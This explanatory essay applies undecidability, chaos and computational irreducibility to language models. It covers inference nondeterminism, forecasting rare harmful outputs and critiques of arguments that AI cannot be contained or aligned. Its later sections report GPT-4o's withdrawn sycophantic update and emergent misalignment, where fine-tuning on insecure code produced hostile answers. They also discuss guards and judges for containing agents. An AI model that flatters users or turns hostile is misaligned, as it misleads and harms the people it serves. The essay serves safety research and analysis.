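1. The prover starts from a number x, squares it T times, and announces the result y.
2. The checker then picks a random prime number ℓ.
3. The prover divides 2^T by ℓ to get a quotient and a remainder r, and sends the checker x raised to the power of the quotient. This is the proof.
4. The checker raises the proof to the power ℓ and multiplies it by x^r. If the result is y, the checker accepts.

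All these calculations keep only the remainder after dividing by N. The check works because the quotient times ℓ, plus r, equals 2^T.

In the example with N = 77, x is 2, T is 10 and y is 16. If the checker picks ℓ = 3, dividing 2^10 by 3 gives a quotient of 341 and a remainder r of 1. The proof is 2^341 mod 77, which is 46. The checker computes 46³ mod 77, which is 8, and multiplies it by 2 to get 16, which matches y.

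Because ℓ is known, the checker can use repeated squaring to quickly find r, the remainder when 2^T is divided by ℓ, without doing the long calculation. Even for 80 trillion squarings, the check takes only a few hundred multiplications. To pass off a wrong result, a prover would need to find an ℓ-th root of the error, and they couldn't know the prime ℓ in advance. Nobody knows how to do that without the secret factors, though it hasn't been proved impossible. Whoever sets up the function must therefore destroy the factors or use a kind of arithmetic that doesn't have them.

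One use of delay functions is in public lotteries. If the winning number comes from a long delay function applied to everyone's entries, nobody can work out the result in time to submit an entry that changes it.

### What follows from universality

The limits are linked in some ways. Some questions about a universal system's long-run behaviour are always undecidable, and if the system runs other programs without much slowdown, some of its runs cannot be sped up much. But not every run is hard to predict, since a universal system can also run a program that prints 1 for ever.

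Undecidability doesn't imply universality either, since Delvenne and colleagues construct an undecidable system that is not universal. For this system, an algorithm can answer every question where a finite run could confirm a "yes", such as whether some trajectory ever enters a given region. But no algorithm can answer every question about its infinite future, such as whether some trajectory stays in a region forever.

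Delvenne and colleagues' definition of universality also excludes systems that only seem to compute. For example, a system might just shift a row of symbols one place to the left at each step. If the starting row contained the complete record of a computer's run, you could find out whether the computer halts by watching the symbols go past, but whoever wrote the row would have done the computing. To rule out such cases, the definition allows a user to specify only finitely many symbols of the starting state.

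### The edge of chaos

Some researchers have proposed a closer link, in which complex computation happens mostly at the boundary between orderly and chaotic behaviour. The idea is best known from a 1990 paper by the computer scientist Christopher Langton, who studied cellular automata. He described each rule by one number, the share of entries in its table that produce anything other than one chosen "quiet" colour.

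*On Artificial Life and Emergent Computation in Physical Substrates* (2020) describes Langton's survey of cellular automaton rules with four colours in which each cell depends on five cells. He varied λ, the fraction of a rule's entries that produce a colour other than a chosen resting colour. As λ rose from zero, the typical behaviour changed from settling down or repeating to looking random. Near this change, in a region called the *edge of chaos*, he found long-lasting patterns that were neither repetitive nor random. He suggested that rules capable of complex computation were most likely to be found there.

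Later work cast doubt on this. *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* points out that Langton's averages lacked the sudden jump of a true phase transition, though there is evidence that the change sharpens as the number of colours increases. In *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield found that a measure of chaotic behaviour rose gradually and varied widely between rules with the same value of Langton's number. They also questioned the assumption that statistics like Langton's show whether a rule can do useful computation.

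Langton's lambda, the share of a rule's outputs that are not the quiet colour, seems not to work at all for the elementary rules, according to *A Sensitivity Analysis of Cellular Automata and Heterogeneous Topology Networks* (2024). In the rule tables given earlier, with white as the quiet colour, rules 30 and 90 both score 4 out of 8, yet rule 90 has a simple shortcut and no one knows of one for rule 30. Rules 110 and 158 both score 5 out of 8, yet rule 110 is universal and rule 158 has a shortcut when it starts from one black cell.

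Prokopenko and colleagues accept a weaker version of the idea. Systems can do some computing tasks well far from the edge of chaos, but there is evidence that being near it helps with general-purpose tasks, because systems there both store and transmit information. They add that a classification of rules covers all starting rows, so it can't show which particular runs will stop.

### A system that is both chaotic and universal

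A fully chaotic system can be universal, so universal computation isn't limited to the edge of chaos. Delvenne and colleagues prove this by constructing such a system. Its states are endless sequences of the symbols 0, 1 and §, and each step deletes the first symbol. One restriction on the sequences makes the system universal. After a 0, n ones and another 0, there must be at least t more zeros before another 1 can appear, unless a § comes first. Here t is greater than the number of steps a certain universal machine takes to halt on input n. If the machine never halts on n, no 1 can appear until after a §.

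A sequence that starts with a 0, n ones and a 0 can therefore reach another 1 without passing a § exactly when the machine halts on input n. So no algorithm can decide for every n whether this is possible.

The system is also chaotic. Two sequences that first differ far to the right count as close together, and each step brings the difference one place nearer, which doubles the distance between them. A § can join any two allowed pieces of sequence, so some trajectory leads from any region to any other. It is therefore easy to answer whether one region can be reached from another, but undecidable whether it can be reached by a route that contains no §.

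This example is unusual, because many familiar chaotic systems have the shadowing property, including the pond's angle-doubling rule. Delvenne and colleagues prove that no system of symbol sequences with this property is universal. To decide whether any trajectory leads from one region to another, an algorithm can run much the same pair of searches as for systems that tolerate noise, allowing smaller and smaller errors at every step. So when the pond's angle is written in binary digits, an algorithm can decide which regions its trajectories can reach, even though the pond is chaotic.

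Delvenne and colleagues suggest that "edge of shadowing property" would be a more accurate name than "edge of chaos". They prove their theorems only for systems of symbol sequences and leave the extension to systems with continuous variables for later work. They didn't know of any cellular automaton that is both chaotic and universal, and in 2017 Prokopenko and colleagues still listed whether one exists as an open question.

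## Are today's AI systems chaotic or irreducible?

Nobody has shown that today's language models are chaotic in the strict sense, or proved that there is no shortcut to computing their outputs. Experiments show that a tiny change can alter the course of a long answer. Researchers can predict some of what a model will do without running it in full, but they mostly predict frequencies and averages rather than exact words.

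### How a language model runs

A *language model* is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next *token* is, given the text so far, where a token is a word or part of a word. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, its *embedding*, and passes these lists through a fixed stack of *layers*, which multiply them by stored numbers called *weights* and combine the results. In a step called *attention*, the network updates each token's list using the lists of earlier tokens. It then uses the last layer's output to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. One pass through the network takes about the same number of operations for any text of a given length.

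To produce an answer, software chooses a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. It usually chooses at random, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how strongly the choice favours high-scoring tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token. The text so far is then the state of a deterministic system, and the network is its update rule.

An *agent* is a language model connected to software that carries out commands in the model's output, such as to search the web or run a program, and adds the results to the text.

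| Level | Undecidability | Chaos | Irreducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | Cannot arise, because the pass always ends | Small changes can grow from layer to layer, but the layers soon run out | Matters little, because anyone with the weights can run the pass |
| Generating an answer | Arises only if the text can grow without limit | Possible, because every token feeds into the next pass | Possible, because each token depends on the ones before it |
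| Agent | Arises only if time and storage are unlimited | Possible, and the environment may be chaotic too | Unavoidable when the agent's task has no shortcut |

Real models and agents have finite memory, so undecidability does not strictly apply to them, although an exhaustive check would take far too long.

An agent's behavior can be irreducible solely because of its task. If someone asks an agent to solve a time-lock puzzle, nobody without the secret factors knows how to get the answer much sooner than the agent's own program will. The same agent's answer to a simple sum is easy to predict.

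### Why one prompt gave 80 different answers

Users often find that a model gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. The differences begin with rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because rounding drops the 0.1, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

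Many engineers blamed the graphics chips that run these models, because the chips' cores work in parallel and may finish in a different order each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives evidence against this. The company's researchers multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on one chip and got identical results. A pass through a language model normally contains no operation whose result depends on the order in which the cores finish.

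They traced the differences to the number of requests from other users. A server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects how the software splits each long sum among the cores, so the computer may add the same numbers in a different order from one request to the next.

To measure the effect, the researchers gave a 235-billion-weight version of the open model Qwen3 the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

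The researchers then rewrote the software so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The change makes the software slower. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first repeatable version and 42 after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same approach in another program for running models. Yuan's *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) proposes storing each weight in 16 bits but doing all the arithmetic in 32. The extra digits make rounding differences smaller, but only a fixed order of addition removes them.

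Rounding can affect training as well as wording. In reinforcement learning, a model's weights change according to scores for its own answers, and engineers often use one program to generate the answers and another to update the weights. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, the model's scores collapsed partway through training when the two programs rounded differently and nobody corrected for the difference. Training went smoothly when the two programs' results matched exactly.

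The 80 answers to one prompt were therefore determined by the server's full input, which included other people's requests. Making a model repeatable ensures that the same input gives the same output, but it does not show what would happen if the input changed slightly.

### Where a small change takes hold

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, tested this second question on a committee of five agents. The agents all ran on the same 7-billion-weight model and debated three designs for public health insurance over 20 rounds at temperature zero. Without interference, every replay matched the original exactly. The researchers then changed the network's internal values once, at a single token, by between a thousandth of their overall size and their full size.

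The effect of a nudge depended on how close the scores of the top two tokens were. The text changed within ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials where they were nearly tied, and in none of the 2,560 trials where the top token was far ahead. One trial in eight was a control with no nudge, and the largest nudge size caused 334 of the 604 changes. Without the two largest sizes, there were 142 changes in 3,840 trials. Nudges calculated to narrow the gap between the top two tokens changed the text in 43% of trials, compared with 2.5% for nudges calculated to widen it.

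The researchers followed 15 of the altered debates to the end. The wording stayed different in all of them, and three ended with a different decision. So changing a single token can reverse a committee's decision. These 15 runs can't show how often that happens, because the researchers chose them after the text had already changed. The experiment also doesn't compare the committee with a single agent, so it can't show that debate magnifies changes.

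*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports some order in such debates. Its model gives each agent a hidden anchor, an initial opinion that keeps pulling on its later ones, and the groups in its experiments settled within the range of their members' anchors. For example, three agents whose anchors were 20%, 50% and 60% support for a plan would settle between 20% and 60%. Like the ball in Lorenz's model, this range limits where the debate can end without showing the route, though it rests on experiments rather than a proof.

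### Does the growth fit the definition of chaos?

In the fish pond, a small error doubles each week on average until it fills the whole range. Jaca, Török and Benedek (*Chaos in reason*, 2026) looked for similar growth in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights. They added a tiny random amount to a prompt's embeddings, the numbers that represent its words, while keeping the words the same. They generated answers at temperature zero and compared the network's internal numbers with and without the change.

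In about 90% of pairs, the two answers were identical at first, and the difference between their internal numbers could even shrink. Eventually one token differed, so each answer continued from a different text, and the difference between the internal numbers jumped almost immediately to about its maximum.

To find what carries the change forward, they also restricted attention to a window of the most recent tokens and varied its length. With a window of one token, the two answers never diverged. With very short windows, the answers diverged almost at once. With medium windows, they again never diverged, because the altered prompt dropped out of the window while both answers were still the same. With long windows, they diverged after a delay. So attention carries the small change forward until it can alter a choice between tokens.

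Disturbances were more orderly within a single pass. They grew in the first few layers, stayed about the same size in the middle and shrank in the last ones. Their size in the middle layers was almost exactly proportional to the size of the original change.

Jaca and colleagues describe the results as hallmark signatures of chaos, because small differences lead to large ones while the internal numbers stay within bounds. But chaos requires tiny differences to grow exponentially on average, and they mostly saw a long delay followed by a jump. They report that exponential curves generally fit their data poorly, and that they could not obtain a reliable overall Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby trajectories separate. Rounding also limits how small a change they can study, because below a certain size the resulting disturbance no longer depends on the original change.

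Choosing a token also discards information. If two runs have slightly different scores but the same winning token, they add the same token to the text, so the difference can disappear. Two different texts are always at least one token apart, so they can't be arbitrarily close. Language models are sensitive to small differences when the top tokens have nearly equal scores, but the evidence so far does not establish that they are chaotic.

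The meaning of their answers may also be more predictable than the wording. The 992 answers and the other eight first diverged in how they named the same birthplace, since Queens is part of New York City. Jaca and colleagues found that answers separated more gradually when they compared the meanings of whole sentences instead of individual tokens.

### Attempts to measure a Lyapunov exponent

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (November 2026) lists the exponent for token-by-token generation in language models as unmeasured and an open problem. Researchers have calculated related quantities for other processes.

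*Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) reports an exponent of 0.196 ± 0.016 for a network that applies the same attention step repeatedly, whereas an ordinary language model has different weights in each layer. If the exponent is the rate per repetition, a small difference grows by about 22% each time. The network has 96 million weights and was trained on a small collection of text. The exponent describes how the network's internal numbers change as the step repeats, not how an answer changes as it grows longer.

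*Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) adapts the definition to ordinary models with a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent", which measures how much a small change grows between one layer and another. A positive value means that those layers amplify the change. It does not establish chaos, because the usual exponent is an average over a long run and a network has only a limited number of layers.

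The standard definition of chaos makes sense for some feedback loops built from a language model. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026), the loop feeds back the average of all the tokens' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, instead of choosing one token, so the state can vary smoothly. Sensitivity is high when the probability is spread over several tokens with very different embeddings, because a small change in the scores then moves the average a long way. It falls towards zero as one token takes nearly all the probability. This fits the committee experiment, in which changes took hold only at near-ties. However, normal generation selects one token at each step, so a positive exponent for this loop would not carry over to normal generation.

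Without a Lyapunov exponent, nobody can use the forecast-horizon formula to calculate how many tokens ahead a model's answer is predictable. A small gap between the scores of the top two candidate tokens is a useful warning that a slight disturbance could change which one the model picks, but a forecaster can't measure that gap until the model reaches that token.

### How often a small model guesses the next tokens

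A full shortcut would find the 1,000th token without computing the 999 before it. No general method for this is known, but many systems save time with *speculative decoding*:

1. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens.
2. The large model checks all of them in one pass, because a single pass gives the probabilities for the next token at every position in the text.
3. The software keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, puts a token from the large model there, and starts the next draft.

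The acceptance rule ensures that the final text has exactly the probabilities that the large model alone would have given it.

In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2023), Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias measured how often a large model accepts tokens drafted by a much smaller one. The large model had 11 billion weights and the smallest drafting model had 77 million, about 140 times fewer. At temperature zero, the large model accepted about 75% of the smallest model's tokens when translating English into German and 65% when summarising news. With random sampling, it accepted 62% and 53%. If each drafted token has a 75% chance of acceptance, independently of the others, a draft of seven yields on average about 3.6 tokens for each pass of the large model. The measured speed-up for translation was 3.4 times.

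This shows that much of a large model's text is easy to guess one token at a time. But the large model still has to check every token, and the definition of irreducibility allows constant-factor speed-ups of three or four times. The large model also corrects the small one after each mistake, much as new measurements correct a weather forecast. Without these corrections, a small model with 75% accuracy per token would have about one chance in three trillion of matching 100 tokens in a row, again treating each guess as independent.

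That figure overstates how hard it is to predict what an answer will mean, because speculative decoding measures only whether the tokens match, and two texts can use different words and mean the same thing.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

A company usually wants to know how often something bad will happen, not which words a model will produce. Before release, the company might try a few thousand prompts, but users may send billions. If each prompt has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of finding none, while a million prompts would produce about ten.

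*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, presents a way to extrapolate from the small test. The researchers estimated the probability that each prompt would produce the bad behaviour, rather than recording only whether it did. When the behaviour is one specific answer, a single pass through the model gives this probability, even if the model would almost never produce that answer. They then looked at how the highest probability rises as the number of prompts grows.

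Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 10^-6, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10^-4. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes it will shrink by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 should have a probability of about 10^-2.67, or one in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about one in 60. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test. The pattern comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

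One set of tests used generated prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, the share was 72%. The method underestimated the risk, which gives false reassurance, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

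They also tried to predict which of two models would find the riskier prompt with the same amount of computing. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, only a little better than the 54% from always picking whichever won more often. When the true risks differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

The method has limits that chaos and irreducibility do not explain. In the tests, deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the evaluation, and the prompts for both always came from the same source. People trying to misuse a model, however, will change their prompts when the first ones fail. Most of the tests also measured the chance of one particular answer, although many different answers could give away the same information. The models were from 2024, several generations behind the current ones.

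Other methods have made mixed progress. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probability of individual rare events in trained models. Standard rare-event methods are hard to apply to text because it changes in whole tokens, so the technique searches among the network's internal numbers, which can change gradually. Developers also want examples of the failures, to see what forms they take. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for producing them. Even for simple behaviours that a text search can detect, such as swearing or switching language, no method it evaluated was both efficient and faithful to what the model would really produce. None of the earlier training methods beat the obvious approach of running the model until it has produced some real examples and then training a copy on them.

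### Estimating averages without running the network

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, wants to understand a network's outputs without sampling them. Its stated goal in *Competing with sampling* is to do this better than anyone could by trying random inputs. A method that worked from the weights might reveal a danger too rare to appear in any test.

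In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a simple type of network over random inputs without running the network on any of them. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers by a table of random weights and then applies a fixed function to each result, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The method starts from a statistical description of the inputs, including their averages and how they vary together, and calculates how each layer changes that description. More detailed descriptions take more computation but can give a more accurate answer.

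In theory, for sufficiently wide networks of fixed depth, the method reaches a given accuracy with fewer operations than sampling, by a factor equal to the width. In tests on networks 256 units wide, with the same number of operations for both, its squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. These comparisons count operations rather than running time, and the current code spends most of its time on steps that add little to the count.

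The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,700 samples takes, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error of under 30%. A sample of 5,700 would almost certainly contain no such event.

But Wu and colleagues have good guarantees only for random weights, and their method does not account for the structure that training gives weights. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the first step in a proof by induction, with trained networks still to be covered.

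*AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center's collection of tiny trained networks, shows how hard that next step is. Several of the networks learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | What the researchers could do from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 12,999 in 13,000 | Calculate the error rate almost exactly |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly match sampling, and more or less understand the network |
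| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Explain some of its parts, but not estimate its accuracy as well as sampling can |

For the smallest network, the researchers divided the possible inputs into regions where the output follows a simple formula, then checked each region. The number of regions grows exponentially with the depth of the calculation, so this is impractical for much larger networks. In the network with 432 weights, they found units that track the largest number so far, but most of the other units are too densely connected to explain this way. They would regard matching sampling on this network as a major breakthrough, although leading language models have billions of weights.

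The group conjectures that some method of reasoning from a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling, given suitable extra information such as a record of how training went. Wu and colleagues suggest testing versions of the idea on the average behaviour of cellular automata. If the conjecture is true, there could be a shortcut for predicting a network's average behaviour even if there is none for its individual outputs. No such method is known for large trained networks, and nobody can yet say whether one is impossible or has just not been found.

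Even a successful method would need a mathematical description of the inputs, which exists for random numbers but not for the questions people will send to a chatbot next year.

### What causes failures of foresight

One way to diagnose a surprising failure is to repeat the test with small, unimportant changes. If the result varies widely, sensitivity to those changes is a likely cause. If the same failure keeps returning, it is a stable property of the system, and testers could have found it by trying the right inputs.

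In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* explained that OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI thought this had weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt before release that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, and its other results looked good. Users noticed the problem almost at once in ordinary conversations. A poor specification of what counts as a good answer and a missing test are enough to explain this failure.

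Changed conditions can also produce failures that experts do not expect. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues, reports that GPT-4o gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, after further training on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The effect did not appear when the training examples contained the same kind of code but the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, reports that experts surveyed before the first paper was published had found the result highly unexpected.

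This is one of the few direct tests of how well people can predict a model's behaviour, and the experts did badly. They had no theory connecting the training examples to the later behaviour, and nobody had run the experiment before. Chaos does not explain their failure, because the effect returned in training runs with different random settings, although its strength varied. Irreducibility does not explain it either, since a modest experiment was enough to reveal the effect.

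Undecidability explains none of these failures, because each involved answers of limited length that anyone could generate and read. Sensitivity explains why an exact answer can vary with server load and why one token can occasionally reverse a committee's decision. Developers can make the answer repeatable by fixing the order of addition. They can also run the committee many times with small variations and report how often it reaches each decision. Irreducibility is the most likely obstacle when an agent runs a long program and nobody knows a faster way to find its result.

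A model may give a harmful answer only when two tokens are almost equally likely, so nobody can predict which users will receive it. But a developer can estimate how many users will receive it if the test includes enough prompts and they resemble the ones people later send.

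## Does the halting problem show that advanced AI cannot be contained or aligned?

The halting problem does not show that advanced AI cannot be contained (stopped from doing harm) or aligned (made to act as people intend). It shows that no single checker can correctly sort every possible program into safe and unsafe. Several papers draw stronger conclusions about advanced AI, but each needs a further step that the theorem doesn't prove.

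### Deciding whether a program will do harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) models a machine far more intelligent than any person as a program R. R takes the state of the world as its input D and acts on the world according to its output. The paper's control procedure must block R whenever running it on D would harm people, and allow it otherwise. This requires an algorithm called Harm, which determines whether running any given program on any given input would harm anyone.

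They prove that Harm cannot exist by showing that it would solve the halting problem:

1. Take any Turing machine T and any input I. Running T on I harms nobody, because the machine has no contact with the outside world.
2. Build a program called HaltHarm, which first runs T on I and then, if that run ever ends, does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm harms people if and only if T halts on I.
4. If Harm were always right about HaltHarm, it would reveal whether any Turing machine halts on any input. Turing proved that no algorithm can do that.

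This proof is correct, but it has little to do with harm. If HaltHarm printed the word "banana" instead of harming people, the same argument would show that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will print "banana".

Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that, because the world is so complex, a superintelligent program R must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, and that its programming language must include at least one harmful operation. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

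The assumption that R can simulate any program is too weak for that conclusion. A program that runs any code it receives and only displays the result on a screen would be universal if it had unlimited memory. But it never uses the harmful operation, so the answer to "will this run harm anyone?" is "no" for every input. The question becomes undecidable for a particular R only if R also lets the outcome of arbitrary simulated programs determine whether it does harm, as HaltHarm does.

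The definition of containment is also very strict, because a control procedure that sometimes blocks harmless runs doesn't count, even if it always protects people. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a cautious procedure that blocks everything it cannot show to be safe. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that complete isolation would mean giving up the machine's benefits. The important practical question is how much of those benefits we would lose with a less extreme form of caution, and undecidability results can't be used to answer it.

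HaltHarm is easy to contain. A guard can let T run for as long as it likes and refuse the harmful operation if the program ever reaches it, without knowing whether T will halt. The control procedure in the paper has to predict the harm because it decides before the run starts. Guarding a real AI system is harder because harmful actions don't come with labels. An email that persuades someone to do something dangerous may look like any other email. Recognising harm would still be hard even if someone could solve the halting problem.

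Two further claims in the paper go beyond the proof. Alfonseca and colleagues write that Harm would have to simulate R, and in their abstract they give the impossibility of such simulations as the reason strict containment is impossible. This assumes that there is no shortcut, which is computational irreducibility rather than undecidability. The pond-keeper proved that the fish density stays between 0 and 1 without simulating a single week, and a checker could sometimes prove a program harmless in the same way. They also write that the best anyone can hope for in practice is a small but positive error rate. But a checker that is allowed to answer "unknown" can be built so that it never approves a harmful program.

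They illustrate the difficulty with about 40 five-state Turing machines that were thought to run forever, though nobody had proved it. A proof completed in 2024 settled all of these cases, which fits their remark that undecidability does not prevent anyone from solving the halting problem for machines of a given size.

### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

Press reports had presented the paper as proof that nobody can design complex AI without unintended consequences. A few weeks after the paper came out, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published a reply. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) argues that if those reports were right, it would make little sense to spend money on formal verification or AI safety.

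CSER's main reply is that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. A program that only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Likewise, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Researchers have also proved that an operating system correctly implements its specification. This is a good answer to Alfonseca and colleagues' claim that verification methods cannot help with machines that run on Turing-complete programming languages, because a language that can express programs nobody can analyse can also express ones we can.

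CSER also questions whether a superintelligent system would need to run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any algorithm, but people have reasons for the calculations they choose, so it would be odd to call them unpredictable in principle. Engineers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines.

That second point is less convincing than it was in 2021, because many AI agents now write and run code, including code that users give them. If the code's result determines what an agent does next, the agent starts to resemble HaltHarm. But its developers can still limit the code's running time and its access to files and networks. Those limits hold whatever the code computes, so nobody has to analyse it first.

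The reply also claims that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. That may be true, but programs that nobody can predict in practice also turn up by accident. For example, nobody designed Antihydra, an unsolved six-state Busy Beaver machine, to be hard to predict. CSER accepts that complex programs can have unintended consequences and considers this a great potential source of risk.

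### Building systems that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They assume there is a *judge*, a program that takes an AI's input and output and returns whether the output is acceptable, and ask whether every output of a given AI passes. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can answer this for all AI systems.

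One proposal is to build systems to be aligned from the start, rather than test whether finished ones are. Developers would start with a few components that they have proved to have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that they have proved to preserve it. Every system built this way would have the property, and there are infinitely many such systems. For example, an image classifier's confidence that a picture shows a cat should lie between 0 and 1. If the last step replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0, the output will be in range whatever the rest of the network does.

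The same idea works for any judge. The system runs the judge on each output and replaces any output the judge rejects with a standard one that it accepts. If the model and the judge always finish, the whole system always satisfies the judge. The difficulty is then writing a good judge, which Melo and colleagues acknowledge is the main obstacle in practice.

They also want every AI system to halt, because the judge cannot assess an output that never arrives. Without a limit, a model that generates text or an agent that works in a loop might never stop. They suggest adding a step counter that eventually forces the system into a final state. Their example has a limit of 2^80 steps and about 32 final states, few enough for experts to examine each one. One processor running a billion steps per second would need about 38 million years to reach that limit, so a useful limit would have to be much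 lower.

Melo and colleagues go too far when they write that making halting decidable also makes a system's other properties decidable. This is true only if there is also a limit on the size of the inputs. Suppose that 0 is an acceptable output and 1 is not:

1. For any Turing machine T, write a program called Timer that reads a number n and runs T for n steps. Timer outputs 1 if T has halted by then, and 0 if it has not.
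2. Timer always halts, because it runs T for only n steps.
3. Timer outputs 1 for some n if and only if T halts.

No algorithm can tell, for every program of this kind, whether it ever gives an unacceptable output, even though they all halt. The paper's example avoids this problem because its inputs have a fixed length of L bits, so a checker could in principle try all 2^L of them. But even a prompt of 100 characters, at eight bits each, has more than 10^240 possible values, which is too many to try.

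A system that always halts can still do harm before it stops. Melo and colleagues accept this and write that decidability "is not a solution for the alignment problem", although the version published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025 has a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They also note that judging outputs one at a time provides no guarantee for an agent that runs in a loop, because each step might be acceptable while the steps together do harm.

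### One finite system and all finite systems

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that restricting AI to finite systems that halt does not solve the problem of verifying alignment. AGI usually means a system that can do any intellectual task that people can. He accepts that a checker could exhaustively test one finite system, but argues that no single algorithm can do this for all finite systems.

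His argument relies on a theorem that the Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A *finite structure* is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as a group of people and a record of who knows whom. A sentence such as "everyone knows someone" may be true in some structures and false in others. For any one finite structure, you can find out by checking every object. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can tell, for every sentence of this kind, whether it is true in all finite structures. The proof again starts from the halting problem:

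1. For any Turing machine, write a sentence that describes a complete run. The objects stand for moments in time and squares on the tape, and the relations record the machine's internal state, the position of its head and the symbol on each square at each moment.
2. The sentence states that the run starts correctly, that every step follows the machine's rules and that the machine halts.
3. If the machine halts, a record of its run is a finite structure in which the sentence is true. If it never halts, no such finite structure exists.
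4. The negation of the sentence is therefore true in all finite structures exactly when the machine runs forever. An algorithm that could always recognise such sentences would solve the halting problem.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that Melo and colleagues' approach provides only a local guarantee. An AGI that modifies itself could become a different finite system, and the guarantee would need to cover that system too.

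He is right to reject their broader claim that halting makes other properties decidable. Timer is also a counterexample, since anyone can check its output for one n, but no algorithm can always settle a question about its output for all n. However, Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not undermine their proposal to build systems from proven components. It rules out a single algorithm that works for every sentence, but people can still prove that particular sentences hold for all finite sizes. For example, a one-line proof shows that the cat classifier's output lies between 0 and 1 for networks of any size.

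The theorem also requires structures of unlimited size. If there is a limit on the hardware an AI system could ever use, the question becomes decidable but intractable, as the halting problem does for a computer with finite memory.

### One word for two obstacles

Gumbau Mezquita uses "unverifiable" to cover both undecidability and PSPACE-hardness, a form of intractability. He credits the term to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who used it more loosely in 2017. Checking all finite systems is undecidable, while checking one finite system against certain complicated specifications is PSPACE-hard. He concludes from these results that no verifier can always be right, always give an answer and always be fast at once.

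The trilemma is correct for the general problem he describes, if P and PSPACE are different classes. But he uses a single word both for questions that no method can always answer and for questions that a method can answer, though sometimes too slowly to be useful. He notes that many specifications are easier to check than the general problem. He also writes that, if P and PSPACE differ, some specifications have no checking method faster than exponential. That doesn't follow, because the assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods, and a method can be slower than polynomial but faster than exponential.

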